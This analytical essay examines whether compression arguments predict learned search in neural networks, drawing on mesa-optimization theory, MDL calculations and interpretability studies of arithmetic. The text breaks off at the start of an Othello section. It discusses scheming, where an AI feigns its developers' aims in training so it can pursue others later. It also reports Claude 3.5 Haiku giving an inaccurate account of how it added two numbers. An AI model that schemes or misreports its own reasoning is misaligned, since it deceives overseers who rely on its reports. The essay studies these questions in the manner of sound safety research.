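# The proves-too-much objection to compression arguments for learned search

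## The argument that compression favors learned search

Proponents of the compression argument in AI safety research reason that neural network training favors policies with short descriptions, that search is a short way to describe a complicated policy, and that training therefore favors networks that search internally. The proves-too-much objection is that the same reasoning would also predict exact algorithms, all-purpose problem solvers and goals of minimal length, whereas trained networks mostly show rules of thumb and a lot of memorization. The dispute matters for safety because a network that searches must have an objective to search for, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warned that this objective might differ from the one the programmers trained the network on.

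A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each setting of the parameters gives one policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input. Training usually starts from a random setting and changes it in small steps, by a method called gradient descent, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. Typically, a great many of the policies the network could express fit the data about equally well, and the argument is about which one training selects.

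### Three policies for one maze

Take a single input, a drawing of a maze with an entrance and an exit, and a network that must output a path.

A lookup policy stores an answer for each input. Given a drawing of a maze, it finds the matching entry and reads off the turns, but it has no entry for a new maze. A heuristic bundle combines many narrow rules, each valid for some inputs, such as preferring corridors that head toward the exit, skipping corridors that visibly dead-end, and turning inward at the outer wall. Together, the rules choose the right turn at most junctions but fail when the correct path doubles back. Learned search generates candidate paths, checks which reach the exit, and selects one, a method that works as well on new mazes as on old ones.

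Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process toward some objective. The training process that produced it is the base optimizer. They define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but optimizes nothing. Good behavior on the training mazes therefore can't show which kind of policy a network has learned, since every kind could produce the same paths there. Predicting which kind it will learn requires another criterion, and the compression argument uses description length.

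### How to measure length

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed code. Naming one square of a chessboard takes 6 bits, because there are 64 squares and 2⁶ = 64.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, regardless of how long the program runs. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The loop has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character, so the string's complexity in that language is at most 344 bits. For a string of fair coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly just contains the string. The idea extends from strings to policies. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines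 the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and changing the programming language can change its value by up to a constant. That constant is negligible for long strings but can easily exceed the difference in length between two short programs.

Minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for choosing the model that minimizes |H| + |D:H|, the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Another of Grünwald's strings has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Suppose it has 2,000 ones in 10,000 places. A model that treats every bit as a fair coin toss takes almost no bits to state but leaves 10,000 bits of data to encode. A model that stores the whole string takes 10,000 bits and leaves no data to encode. The model "each bit is a 1 with probability 0.2" takes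 perhaps 10 bits and reduces the data to about 7,219 bits, for a total near 7,229, so MDL selects it. The model that stores the string is a small lookup policy, and MDL rejects it even though it fits the data perfectly.

For neural networks, |D:H| is the negative log-likelihood, a standard training loss, as Shaw and colleagues point out. But that loss does not penalize |H|. If training favors short policies, something else must cause that preference.

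### The 2019 argument, premise by premise

Hubinger and colleagues begin from the premise that some tasks require a very complex policy. Tic-tac-toe is one of many tasks that don't, since a network can play it perfectly with simple rules and no search.

They then claim that base optimizers generally favor simpler policies, for three reasons. First, programmers can add explicit penalties, for instance on large parameters, or constraints such as weight-sharing, which makes different parts of a network reuse the same numbers. Second, the architecture itself can favor simplicity. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty. Third, a network of a given size can represent only functions of limited complexity, so training for performance favors compressed policies that make the most of that capacity.

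The point about capacity seems to be a problem for an argument about future systems, since networks keep getting bigger. Hubinger addressed this in a December 2019 follow-up essay, *Inductive biases stick around*. He relied on double descent, the finding that as models grow, test error can fall, rise, and then fall again after the models already fit the training data perfectly. Past that point a larger model can't fit the training data any better, so Hubinger inferred that it improves by being simpler, in some sense that ignores the noise in its weights. He conceded that the literal Kolmogorov complexity of the weights probably goes up.

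The phrase "in some sense" leaves open which kind of simplicity training prefers. One commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* observed that people in machine learning use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions, which are different properties. The usual penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. If training prefers smoothness, the claim that it prefers short programs needs a separate defense. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) still describe it as debated whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with more parameters than their data require.

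The remaining premise is that search encodes a complex policy briefly. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it implements, because the network needs to contain only a way to search for the policy's details, not the details themselves. It can also store less background knowledge, because it can identify which features of its environment matter while it runs. They expect the effect to be largest where the details vary enormously but the high-level structure stays the same, as in chess, where tree search guided by heuristics plays well across a vast number of positions. Random noise, by contrast, has no shared structure for a classifier to compress.

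Together, the premises imply that, all else being equal, training favors mesa-optimizers when the task is complex enough.

### The maze in numbers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a training environment that contains only one maze. If the maze is long, a list of every turn has a high description length, while a general routine for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. So if the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training might find a policy that solves all mazes, even though the environment contained only one. They give no figures for these description lengths.

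If every junction on the path offers a choice of left, straight or right, storing one choice takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and storing a path of *n* junctions takes 1.585*n* bits. The routine could be breadth-first search, which extends every partial path one step at a time until one reaches the exit. It takes about 200 characters in a language like Python, or 1,600 bits. The maze adds no bits because it is given as input. Both policies solve the training maze perfectly, so |D:H| is zero for both and only |H| counts. The routine is shorter than the stored path when 1.585*n* exceeds 1,600, which happens at 1,010 junctions. A routine ten times as long would move the crossover to about 10,100 junctions.

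Real training sets contain more than one maze, which greatly strengthens the case for search. Storing the turns for 100 unrelated mazes takes 100 times as much space as for one, but the search routine stays the same length, so the crossover drops to 11 junctions per maze.

The comparison leaves out the heuristic bundle, however. Suppose 400 bits of rules get 90% of the junctions right, and the policy stores a correction for each of the others. Marking where the errors fall takes about 0.469 bits per junction, and saying which of the two remaining directions is correct adds 0.1 on average, so the total is 400 + 0.569*n*. For a single maze the figures are then:

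| Junctions | Stored turns (bits) | Heuristics plus corrections (bits) | Search routine (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 158 | 457 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,585 | 969 | 1,600 |
| 2,000 | 3,170 | 1,538 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 7,925 | 3,245 | 1,600 |

Between roughly 400 and 2,100 junctions, the bundle of heuristics is the shortest policy. The 400 bits and the 90% are invented, and other values would widen this range or eliminate it. But the maze example only shows that search is shorter than a lookup policy on a long enough maze. Whether search is also shorter than a decent set of heuristics depends on how good the heuristics are and how many bits the exceptions take, and nobody has those numbers for most tasks that people train networks on.

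The 1,600-bit figure also assumes a language with loops. Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* noted that a basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per forward pass (one run from input to output), so every round of a search loop needs its own weights. The search routine therefore takes more bits as the maze gets longer. If each extra junction adds more than 1.585 bits of weights, search never becomes the shorter policy for a single maze. It can still be shorter across many mazes, since the same weights serve all of them. Recurrent networks mostly avoid the problem because they reuse the same weights at each step.

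### Wentworth's version

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), proposed a more specific mechanism for the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search*. When a policy needs fewer parameters, more parameters are free to vary without changing what the network does. A compact policy therefore fills a larger volume of parameter space, so training is more likely to find it.

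A toy calculation shows how strong this effect would be. Let each parameter take 256 distinguishable values, which is 8 bits. A policy that fixes *m* of a network's *N* parameters and leaves the rest free occupies 256^(*N*−*m*) settings. A policy that does the same job with ten fewer fixed parameters saves 80 bits, and each bit saved doubles the number of settings, so it occupies 2⁸⁰ times as many, or about 10²⁴. If training amounted to drawing at random from the settings that fit the data, it would almost never return the longer policy. However, gradient descent does not draw at random, and this calculation does not show whether it can reach the compact policy at all.

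Ivan Vendrov, who had just published a critique of the compression argument, doubted the premise about free parameters in a comment on Wentworth's essay. He argued that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he estimated that they could shrink it only by a factor of about 2 before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a region of parameter space is very large even if only half its directions are flat, and that a flat direction need not correspond to any single parameter an engineer could delete. Setting aside models that are too small, the reply seems right to me, because poor shrinkage is weak evidence against large volumes. But it doesn't show that the policy filling the volume is a search.

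Wentworth also defined general-purpose search broadly, as any process that takes in a problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it, whether or not it lists candidates and scores them. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, such a process might first work out how to reach Sacramento. It can also find its own heuristics by dropping constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, it can use straight-line distance to help choose which corridor to try. Because solving a problem means solving many subproblems, he expected compactness to favor one reusable routine that accepts any goal. The broad definition makes this prediction easier to satisfy. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that the definition seems to count matrix inversion, a fixed formula for fitting a line to data, as search.

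In a forum comment that same August, Wentworth drew the stronger conclusion. On the rival view, a trained agent would contain a bundle of heuristics, each triggered by particular situations and steering toward whatever had earned reward there before. Wentworth wrote that one can "probably rule out" such a bundle insofar as it is a much less compact encoding than a search process with simple objectives. He offered no measurement comparing the two.

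### The hedges in the 2019 paper

Hubinger and colleagues were more guarded. They wrote that a table that learns the output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer, while a process that looks for the shortest source code might more plausibly find one. For realistic training methods, which fall between these extremes, they thought it less clear how strongly selection favors mesa-optimizers. They noted that a penalty on running time would disfavor search, and that gradient descent has to be able to reach a search procedure by steps that mostly improve performance. They also argued for search from the diversity of environments, an argument that does not depend on compression.

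They pictured many networks of their day as bundles of heuristics. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it seemed better for training to do most of the optimization and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They also pointed out a disanalogy with evolution, which selects DNA that specifies a brain only indirectly, so the design must pass through a narrow channel. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such channel.

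In their conclusion, Hubinger and colleagues call the work "still only speculative". They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also doubted that anyone could easily tell whether a given network was doing it, because tools for interpreting networks were limited and "optimizer" had no general, precise definition.

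## How the proves-too-much objection works

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the greatest conceivable being and argued that such a being must exist, because existing is greater than not existing. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. There is no such island, so Anselm's proof had to contain an error, and Gaunilo could know this without finding it.

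According to Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*, a proves-too-much objection can mean three things. The argument may be valid but have a false premise, it may have true premises but an invalid form, or, more modestly, its premises may lend the conclusion some support without settling it.

The reply can also fail. The essay *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much* warns that a parallel case tests only an argument's logical form, which a sound argument can share with arguments that have false premises. A defender of Anselm can say that greatness has a maximum for gods but not for islands, since an island could always have one more palm tree. Gaunilo's premise would then be false while Anselm's might still be true. So the parallel has to use the same premise. It also has to use that premise at the same strength, because training can favor short descriptions more or less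 strongly. If mild pressure toward short descriptions is enough to produce search but only strong pressure produces exact algorithms, a network without exact algorithms may still search.

### The objection in steps

The objection seldom appears whole in print. Put together from its scattered parts, it runs as follows.

1. The compression argument assumes that training favors short descriptions strongly enough to select search over a bundle of heuristics.
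2. For a task with an exact rule, such as addition, an exact algorithm is usually shorter than the rules of thumb and stored exceptions that approximate it. The premise therefore predicts exact algorithms.
3. A universal solver is one short program that can solve any problem in a very broad class, given enough time. It is shorter than a separate method for each kind of problem, so the premise predicts universal solvers.
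4. A network that searches has to store an objective, and a shorter objective makes a shorter policy. The premise therefore predicts minimal goals, meaning objectives with close to the shortest possible description.
5. Trained networks mostly show approximate heuristics.
6. They also memorize a lot of their training data, which takes up bits.
7. So the premise is either false or too loose to predict search.

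The claims about heuristics and memorization both have some empirical support in the machine-learning literature. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that trained networks often arrive at approximations even when their architecture can express a perfect solution. Brown, Bun and colleagues note in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that modern models frequently encode surprising amounts of information about individual inputs, and in extreme cases memorize whole examples. But these observations count against the compression argument only if it makes the three predictions, which depends on how strong the pressure is.

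### The break-even pressure

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyze an idealized learner that picks the rule with the lowest score on

λ|H| + |D:H|,

where λ, the pressure strength, is the weight on a bit of model description relative to a bit of data fit. At λ = 1 the learner follows standard MDL. As λ approaches 0, it selects the shortest of the rules that fit the data perfectly, if there are any. Whether gradient descent behaves like this learner at any value of λ is an open question, but the compression argument needs something of the kind to be true.

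Suppose search takes S fewer bits to describe than a bundle of heuristics but fits the data worse, by E bits. Search has the lower score when

λ(|H| − S) + |D:H| + E < λ|H| + |D:H|,

which simplifies to λS > E. So search wins only when λ exceeds E/S, its break-even value.

An exact algorithm has its own break-even value, which may be quite different. Suppose a network learns two unrelated tasks in one training run, so that λ is the same for both. One task is planning routes, where search sometimes runs out of steps before it finds the best route. The other is addition, learned from schoolchildren's homework. The homework contains mistakes, so a bundle of rules that reproduces the common mistakes fits the data better than correct addition does. All the figures are invented.

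| Policy | Description (bits) | Fit (bits) | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes: heuristics | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| Routes: search | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 2,900 | 4,400 |
| Addition: heuristics | 1,500 | 600 | 750 | 1,350 | 2,100 |
| Addition: exact algorithm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Search requires 400 bits and saves 2,000, so it breaks even at λ = 0.2. The exact addition algorithm also requires 400 bits but saves only 500, so it breaks even at λ = 0.8. When λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the network uses search to find routes and rules of thumb to add numbers. Finding those rules of thumb shows that λ is below 0.8, which is no evidence against search.

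Now suppose the homework has fewer mistakes, and exact addition loses only 50 bits of fit. Its break-even value drops to 0.1. If the network still adds by rules of thumb, λ must be below 0.1, which is too weak to produce search, so the objection works in this version.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out that the number of bits needed to describe a model is fixed, while the extra bits from a poor fit grow with every example. If search misses the best route equally often in a training set ten times as large, E rises from 400 to 4,000 bits and the break-even value from 0.2 to 2. The heuristics would then score better even under full MDL, assuming that they still work as well without any new rules. That assumption is doubtful for varied routes, and Hubinger and colleagues would deny it, since they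 expect search to do best where the details vary enormously. Still, because the extra bits grow with the data, a proponent has to show both that search is short and that it fits about as well as its rivals.

### When weak pressure is no excuse

If the addition problems contain no mistakes, the exact algorithm fits them perfectly. No rival can fit them better, so E is zero or negative. If the algorithm is also shorter than its rivals, S is positive and λ > E/S holds for every positive λ, so even a tiny preference for short descriptions would select the exact algorithm.

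So a proponent who admits that networks lack such an algorithm cannot attribute this to weak pressure. They could argue instead that the algorithm is not short when a network has to express it, or that gradient descent can't reach it through steps that each improve the loss. Either might be true, but either could also apply to search, and the proponent then has to explain why it doesn't.

The other two predictions are less secure. A universal solver may save many bits, but it can take enormously long to run, and a network has only a fixed number of sequential steps in a forward pass. A solver that runs out of steps gives wrong answers, so E could be huge. A minimal goal has no offsetting drawback only if the network would do just as well in training with it as with a longer one. The objection is therefore strongest for exact algorithms on error-free data.

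### Program length and weight length

A routine for adding numbers column by column is short in Python but, like the maze search, may take many more bits to encode in the weights of a feedforward network. Marty and colleagues make the related point that a model's length depends on the learning algorithm, which can have built-in knowledge of the task.

The essay *Simple versus Short* goes further, arguing that nobody should presume a fundamental connection between the simplicity bias of neural networks and any simple notion of description length until someone proves the relevant results. In its example, the complexity measure from statistical learning theory depends on an algorithm's structure as well as its number of effective parameters.

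In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius is more hopeful. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Lucius sketches a derivation in which fitting a big function by gradient descent roughly approximates this method, though he admits to "a lot of hand waving".

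If *Simple versus Short* is right, the objection can no longer rely on exact algorithms being short in the sense that matters. This weakens the compression argument just as much, because it also relies on how short a search routine is when a programmer writes it down.

### Luck on finite data

The exact algorithm can also lose because a longer rule fits the training sample better by chance. Zhu and Srebro construct a worst case in which a simple rule gets 90% of yes-or-no labels right, and infinitely many worse rules each get 70% right, with independent errors. A given bad rule fits all *m* training labels with probability 0.7^*m*, so a learner would need to look through about 1/0.7^*m* of them to find one that does. Specifying that rule takes about 0.515*m* bits. The good rule is short, but recording its errors takes about 0.469*m* bits. On a large sample, the lucky rule has the lower score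 whenever 0.515λ < 0.469, or λ is below about 0.91.

Abudy and colleagues found a milder effect in practice. They compared exact networks for six simple formal languages, such as strings of well-matched parentheses, with networks that a search procedure evolved from them under standard training objectives. In all six languages, the exact network was shorter, but the evolved networks fit the training sample slightly better. The evolved networks had picked up accidental patterns in the sample and predicted new strings worse. In these cases, an exact network scores better overall only if λ is above some positive value.

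None of this helps explain a failure to learn exact addition from error-free examples, because the correct rule already fits those examples perfectly and no other rule could fit them better by luck.

### The overfitting parallel

A similar dispute took place in 2024 over scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had given a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. So there are "more" schemers, and training will probably produce one. Carlsmith preferred a hazier version, on which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

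Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts massive overfitting. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on inputs outside its training set, so there are "more" networks that overfit. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer on all 992. Practically all of those functions are useless on new problems, yet the trained network generalized. Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that overfitting networks exist, from work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on the training data and chance accuracy on new data.

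Carlsmith accepted that his style of reasoning would have given overfitting a high probability in advance, but he denied that this was a mistake. If you know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Chinese is a sensible guess. If you then learn that he went golfing last week, even though the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses, you have learned something about his leisure habits but very little about where he ate. Carlsmith argued that the absence of overfitting counts against scheming only if someone can name a property that training favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might well be simple.

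The objection to the compression argument has the same structure as Belrose and Pope's objection, and Carlsmith's reply applies to it too. If networks don't learn exact algorithms, that is evidence about what training prefers, but a critic still has to say which property training prefers and why search would lack it. For example, a preference for policies that need few sequential steps would meet this requirement, because it counts against long searches as well as long exact calculations.

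The parallel fails because the overfitting parody counts all functions as equally likely, and the compression argument does not. Hubinger made this point in the discussion of the essay, replying that one should count the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, and that simple functions have far more of them. A typical function among the 10^430,096,561 takes about 179 megabytes to write down, so a preference for short descriptions gives it almost no probability.

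Belrose and Pope also offered a parody of the simplicity argument. An overfitting network could output a constant on every new input, which is simpler than adding, so a simplicity bias should favor it. Carlsmith doubted that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function was simple, and the arithmetic supports him. The network would have to store 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits in total, while a short program for addition needs perhaps a tenth of that. Both fit the training data perfectly, so any positive λ favors the addition program.

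The compression argument correctly predicts that networks generalize, while the crude counting argument does not. But the calculation that favors addition over a table of stored sums favors exact addition of numbers of any length. A network that handles new four-digit problems with approximate methods has generalized, but not in the way the calculation predicts.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

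The strong conclusion is that the premise is false, that is, training does not favor short descriptions in any sense that could select search. To establish this, a critic needs a task on which networks fail to learn the exact algorithm even though it is short in the network's own weights, fits at least as well as its rivals, and can be reached by gradient descent. The length in weights is especially hard to measure.

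The weak conclusion, which needs much less support, is that the premise is too loose to predict search in particular. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. "Training favors short policies" is similarly incomplete until someone specifies which code measures the length, how large λ is and which policies training can reach. Some choices give search without exact algorithms, as in the routes and homework example, and others give neither.

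The weak conclusion leaves open that networks will search, and that compression is some evidence that they will. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the similar view that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training really works. The weak conclusion would do little to undermine Hubinger and colleagues, who claimed only that a bias toward simplicity favors search when other things are equal. It is a bigger problem for Wentworth, who thought that compactness could probably rule out a bundle of heuristics.

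## Do networks learn exact algorithms? Evidence from arithmetic, games and physics

Addition is a good test of the compression argument because its exact algorithm is short. A Python program that adds two numbers of any length column by column, with carrying, takes about 140 characters, or roughly 1,100 bits. A table of the sums for all 90,601 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300 takes about 836,000 bits, at about 9.2 bits per sum. If training strongly favors short descriptions, a language model that has seen a lot of arithmetic should end up much closer to the program than to the table.

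No network can carry digits across an unlimited number of columns in one forward pass, so the prediction is fair only for numbers up to some size. Within that range, the network should get every sum right, using the same procedure for every pair of numbers.

### Four language models and 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are transformers, as most language models are, and process text as chunks called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately. In Llama3-8B, a number below 1,000 is one token.

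To find the components that do arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with what it had produced for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. They averaged the effect over 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic prompts. In Llama3-8B, the circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favored the right answer.

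They then looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Many fired in recognizable patterns, some when the result fell in a certain range and others when a number had a particular remainder or a particular digit in one place. The researchers counted a neuron as a heuristic if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most fit its pattern. By that test, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation were heuristics.

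One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. It can't distinguish 158 from 171. But if a second neuron supports results ending in 8, and a third supports results with a 5 in the tens place, the three together can pick out the answer. The first neuron supports 31 numbers. Only 158, 168 and 178 of these end in 8, and of those three only 158 has a 5 in the tens place. Each neuron adds a little support, and 158 gets the most because all three support it, so the network reaches the answer without borrowing from the tens column as a schoolchild would.

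Two experiments tested whether these neurons produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off every neuron of a given heuristic type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell more on prompts that the heuristic applied to than on others. The loss was only partial because several unrelated heuristics support each answer. In the second, the researchers took one prompt at a time and switched off neurons from the heuristics that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply.

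Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign of another mechanism. But these results cover only problems that Pythia solves, and with numbers up to 300 it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

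The paper concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. The description lengths are roughly consistent with this. Even at one byte per rule, which is surely too little, a list of 3,200 rules takes 25,600 bits. That is 23 times as long as the Python program and about 3% as long as the table.

This seems to count against the compression argument. Llama3-8B gets about 97% of these additions right, so the exact algorithm would be more accurate as well as shorter. Weak pressure therefore can't explain why the model lacks it. Either exact addition takes a long description in a network's weights, or training can't reach it.

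### Addition by rotation

Other researchers have found more structure in much the same models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size, along a line, and partly by its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

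They propose that the models add by turning these dials, a method called the Clock algorithm. On the ten-step dial, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the hand points at 5. On the hundred-step dial, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, so the hand points at 95. The line then separates 95 from 195.

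As evidence, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal representation of that number with a fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, the helix supported the right answer about 86% as strongly as the real representation did. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later neurons turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one. They say the Clock may be one of several methods, and the evidence for it is weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

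The Clock and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the ten-step dial for the sum will fire whenever the result ends in a particular digit, such as 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a last-digit heuristic. They admit that people chose the categories and that a network's own abstractions might be different. They also argue that the periodic features earlier work found in models doing addition are only part of a more complex mechanism.

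If the models run the Clock, they don't run it exactly:

| Model | Kantamneni and Tegmark: additions up to 99 + 99 | Nikankin and colleagues: additions up to 300 + 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama3-8B or 3.1-8B | 98.0% | 97% |

Part of the drop for the two older models comes from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions that helped. Still, even with those instructions, GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which an exact algorithm would not do.

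The Clock can be stated briefly, since one rule covers every pair of numbers, but GPT-J spreads the computation over thousands of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled 4,587 of them with a formula that has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. At 8 bits per number, this description takes about 990,000 bits, while a plain table of all 10,000 sums would take about 76,000. The 990,000 is only an upper bound, since a better description might be much shorter. Even so, a network can follow a short rule without storing it in a short form. This matters for Wentworth's version of the compression argument, which depends on how many parameters a policy constrains, however briefly the policy can be explained.

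### A rough answer and an exact last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, uses something in between. Anthropic researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other uses a memorized fact about the last digits, that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

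The last-digit path is exact and compact, since it needs only the table of one-digit sums. The approximate path replaces carrying, and it works as long as its estimate is within 5 of the true sum. With twenty-digit numbers, though, a rough size and a last digit would leave most of the middle digits undetermined. The compression argument predicts a method that extends to large numbers, but this one works well only for small ones.

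The same study also found evidence that favors proponents. The component that handles 6 plus 9 is active far outside arithmetic exercises. For example, it helps predict the end time of an astronomical observation and the year of a journal volume from the volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the component that handles 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should. If a policy is under pressure to be short, one would expect it to store a fact once and use it everywhere. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) pursues a similar question. It identifies the most important neurons separately for sums in symbols, word problems and code, then takes the overlap to isolate the circuit they share.

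It is too early to choose among these accounts. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence for heuristics and for more structured, digit-by-digit mechanisms, and concludes that there is still no unified understanding. Much stronger systems have also replaced even the most recent model described so far, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Current models can do long sums exactly by writing out the steps, but that is separate from what happens inside one forward pass.

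### When the network can see the digits

Single tokens for whole numbers make the schoolbook method harder to learn. The token for 226 doesn't show that its digits are 2, 2 and 6. To add by columns, a network would first have to store the digits of a thousand tokens, which takes about 10,000 bits, or nine times the length of the program itself. Heuristics also need information about each number, so single tokens make them harder to learn too. But Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which read one digit at a time might give different results.

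Small transformers trained only on arithmetic come closer to the schoolbook method when their input keeps the digits separate. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. The training data covered at most 320,000 of the 10 billion possible problems, so the model couldn't have relied on stored answers. It learned the units digit first, because that needs no carry, and it used different attention heads for adding a column and for bringing in a carry from the column to its right.

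The network was weak at carries that run through several columns. In 27,996 + 12,004 = 40,000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of both numbers, but each attention head concentrated on only three adjacent columns. A rule that uses three columns fails only when the two columns to the right of the digit being computed both add up to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them. With random digits this happens about once in 200 answer digits, so the limitation causes few errors in training. If using more columns takes extra weights, the three-column rule is shorter than the exact one when encoded in the network, and a preference for short descriptions would favor the approximation.

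Training can produce an exact method, however. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer model split addition into a separate stream for each digit and did badly on a rare kind of problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) then trained a transformer on addition and fully verified its method, which has no known failure modes. Small networks can also learn exact modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. So a transformer's weights can hold an exact addition algorithm and gradient descent can find it, at least when the network has nothing else to learn. General language models like those Nikankin and colleagues studied have much else to learn, and the comparison doesn't show whether that, the tokens or something else keeps them from exact addition.

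### Othello in eight layers

Results from the board game Othello are similar but have a different explanation. A player may place a piece on an empty square if a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs from that square to one of the player's own. The opponent's pieces on that line then become the player's. A short program can track the board and list the legal moves.

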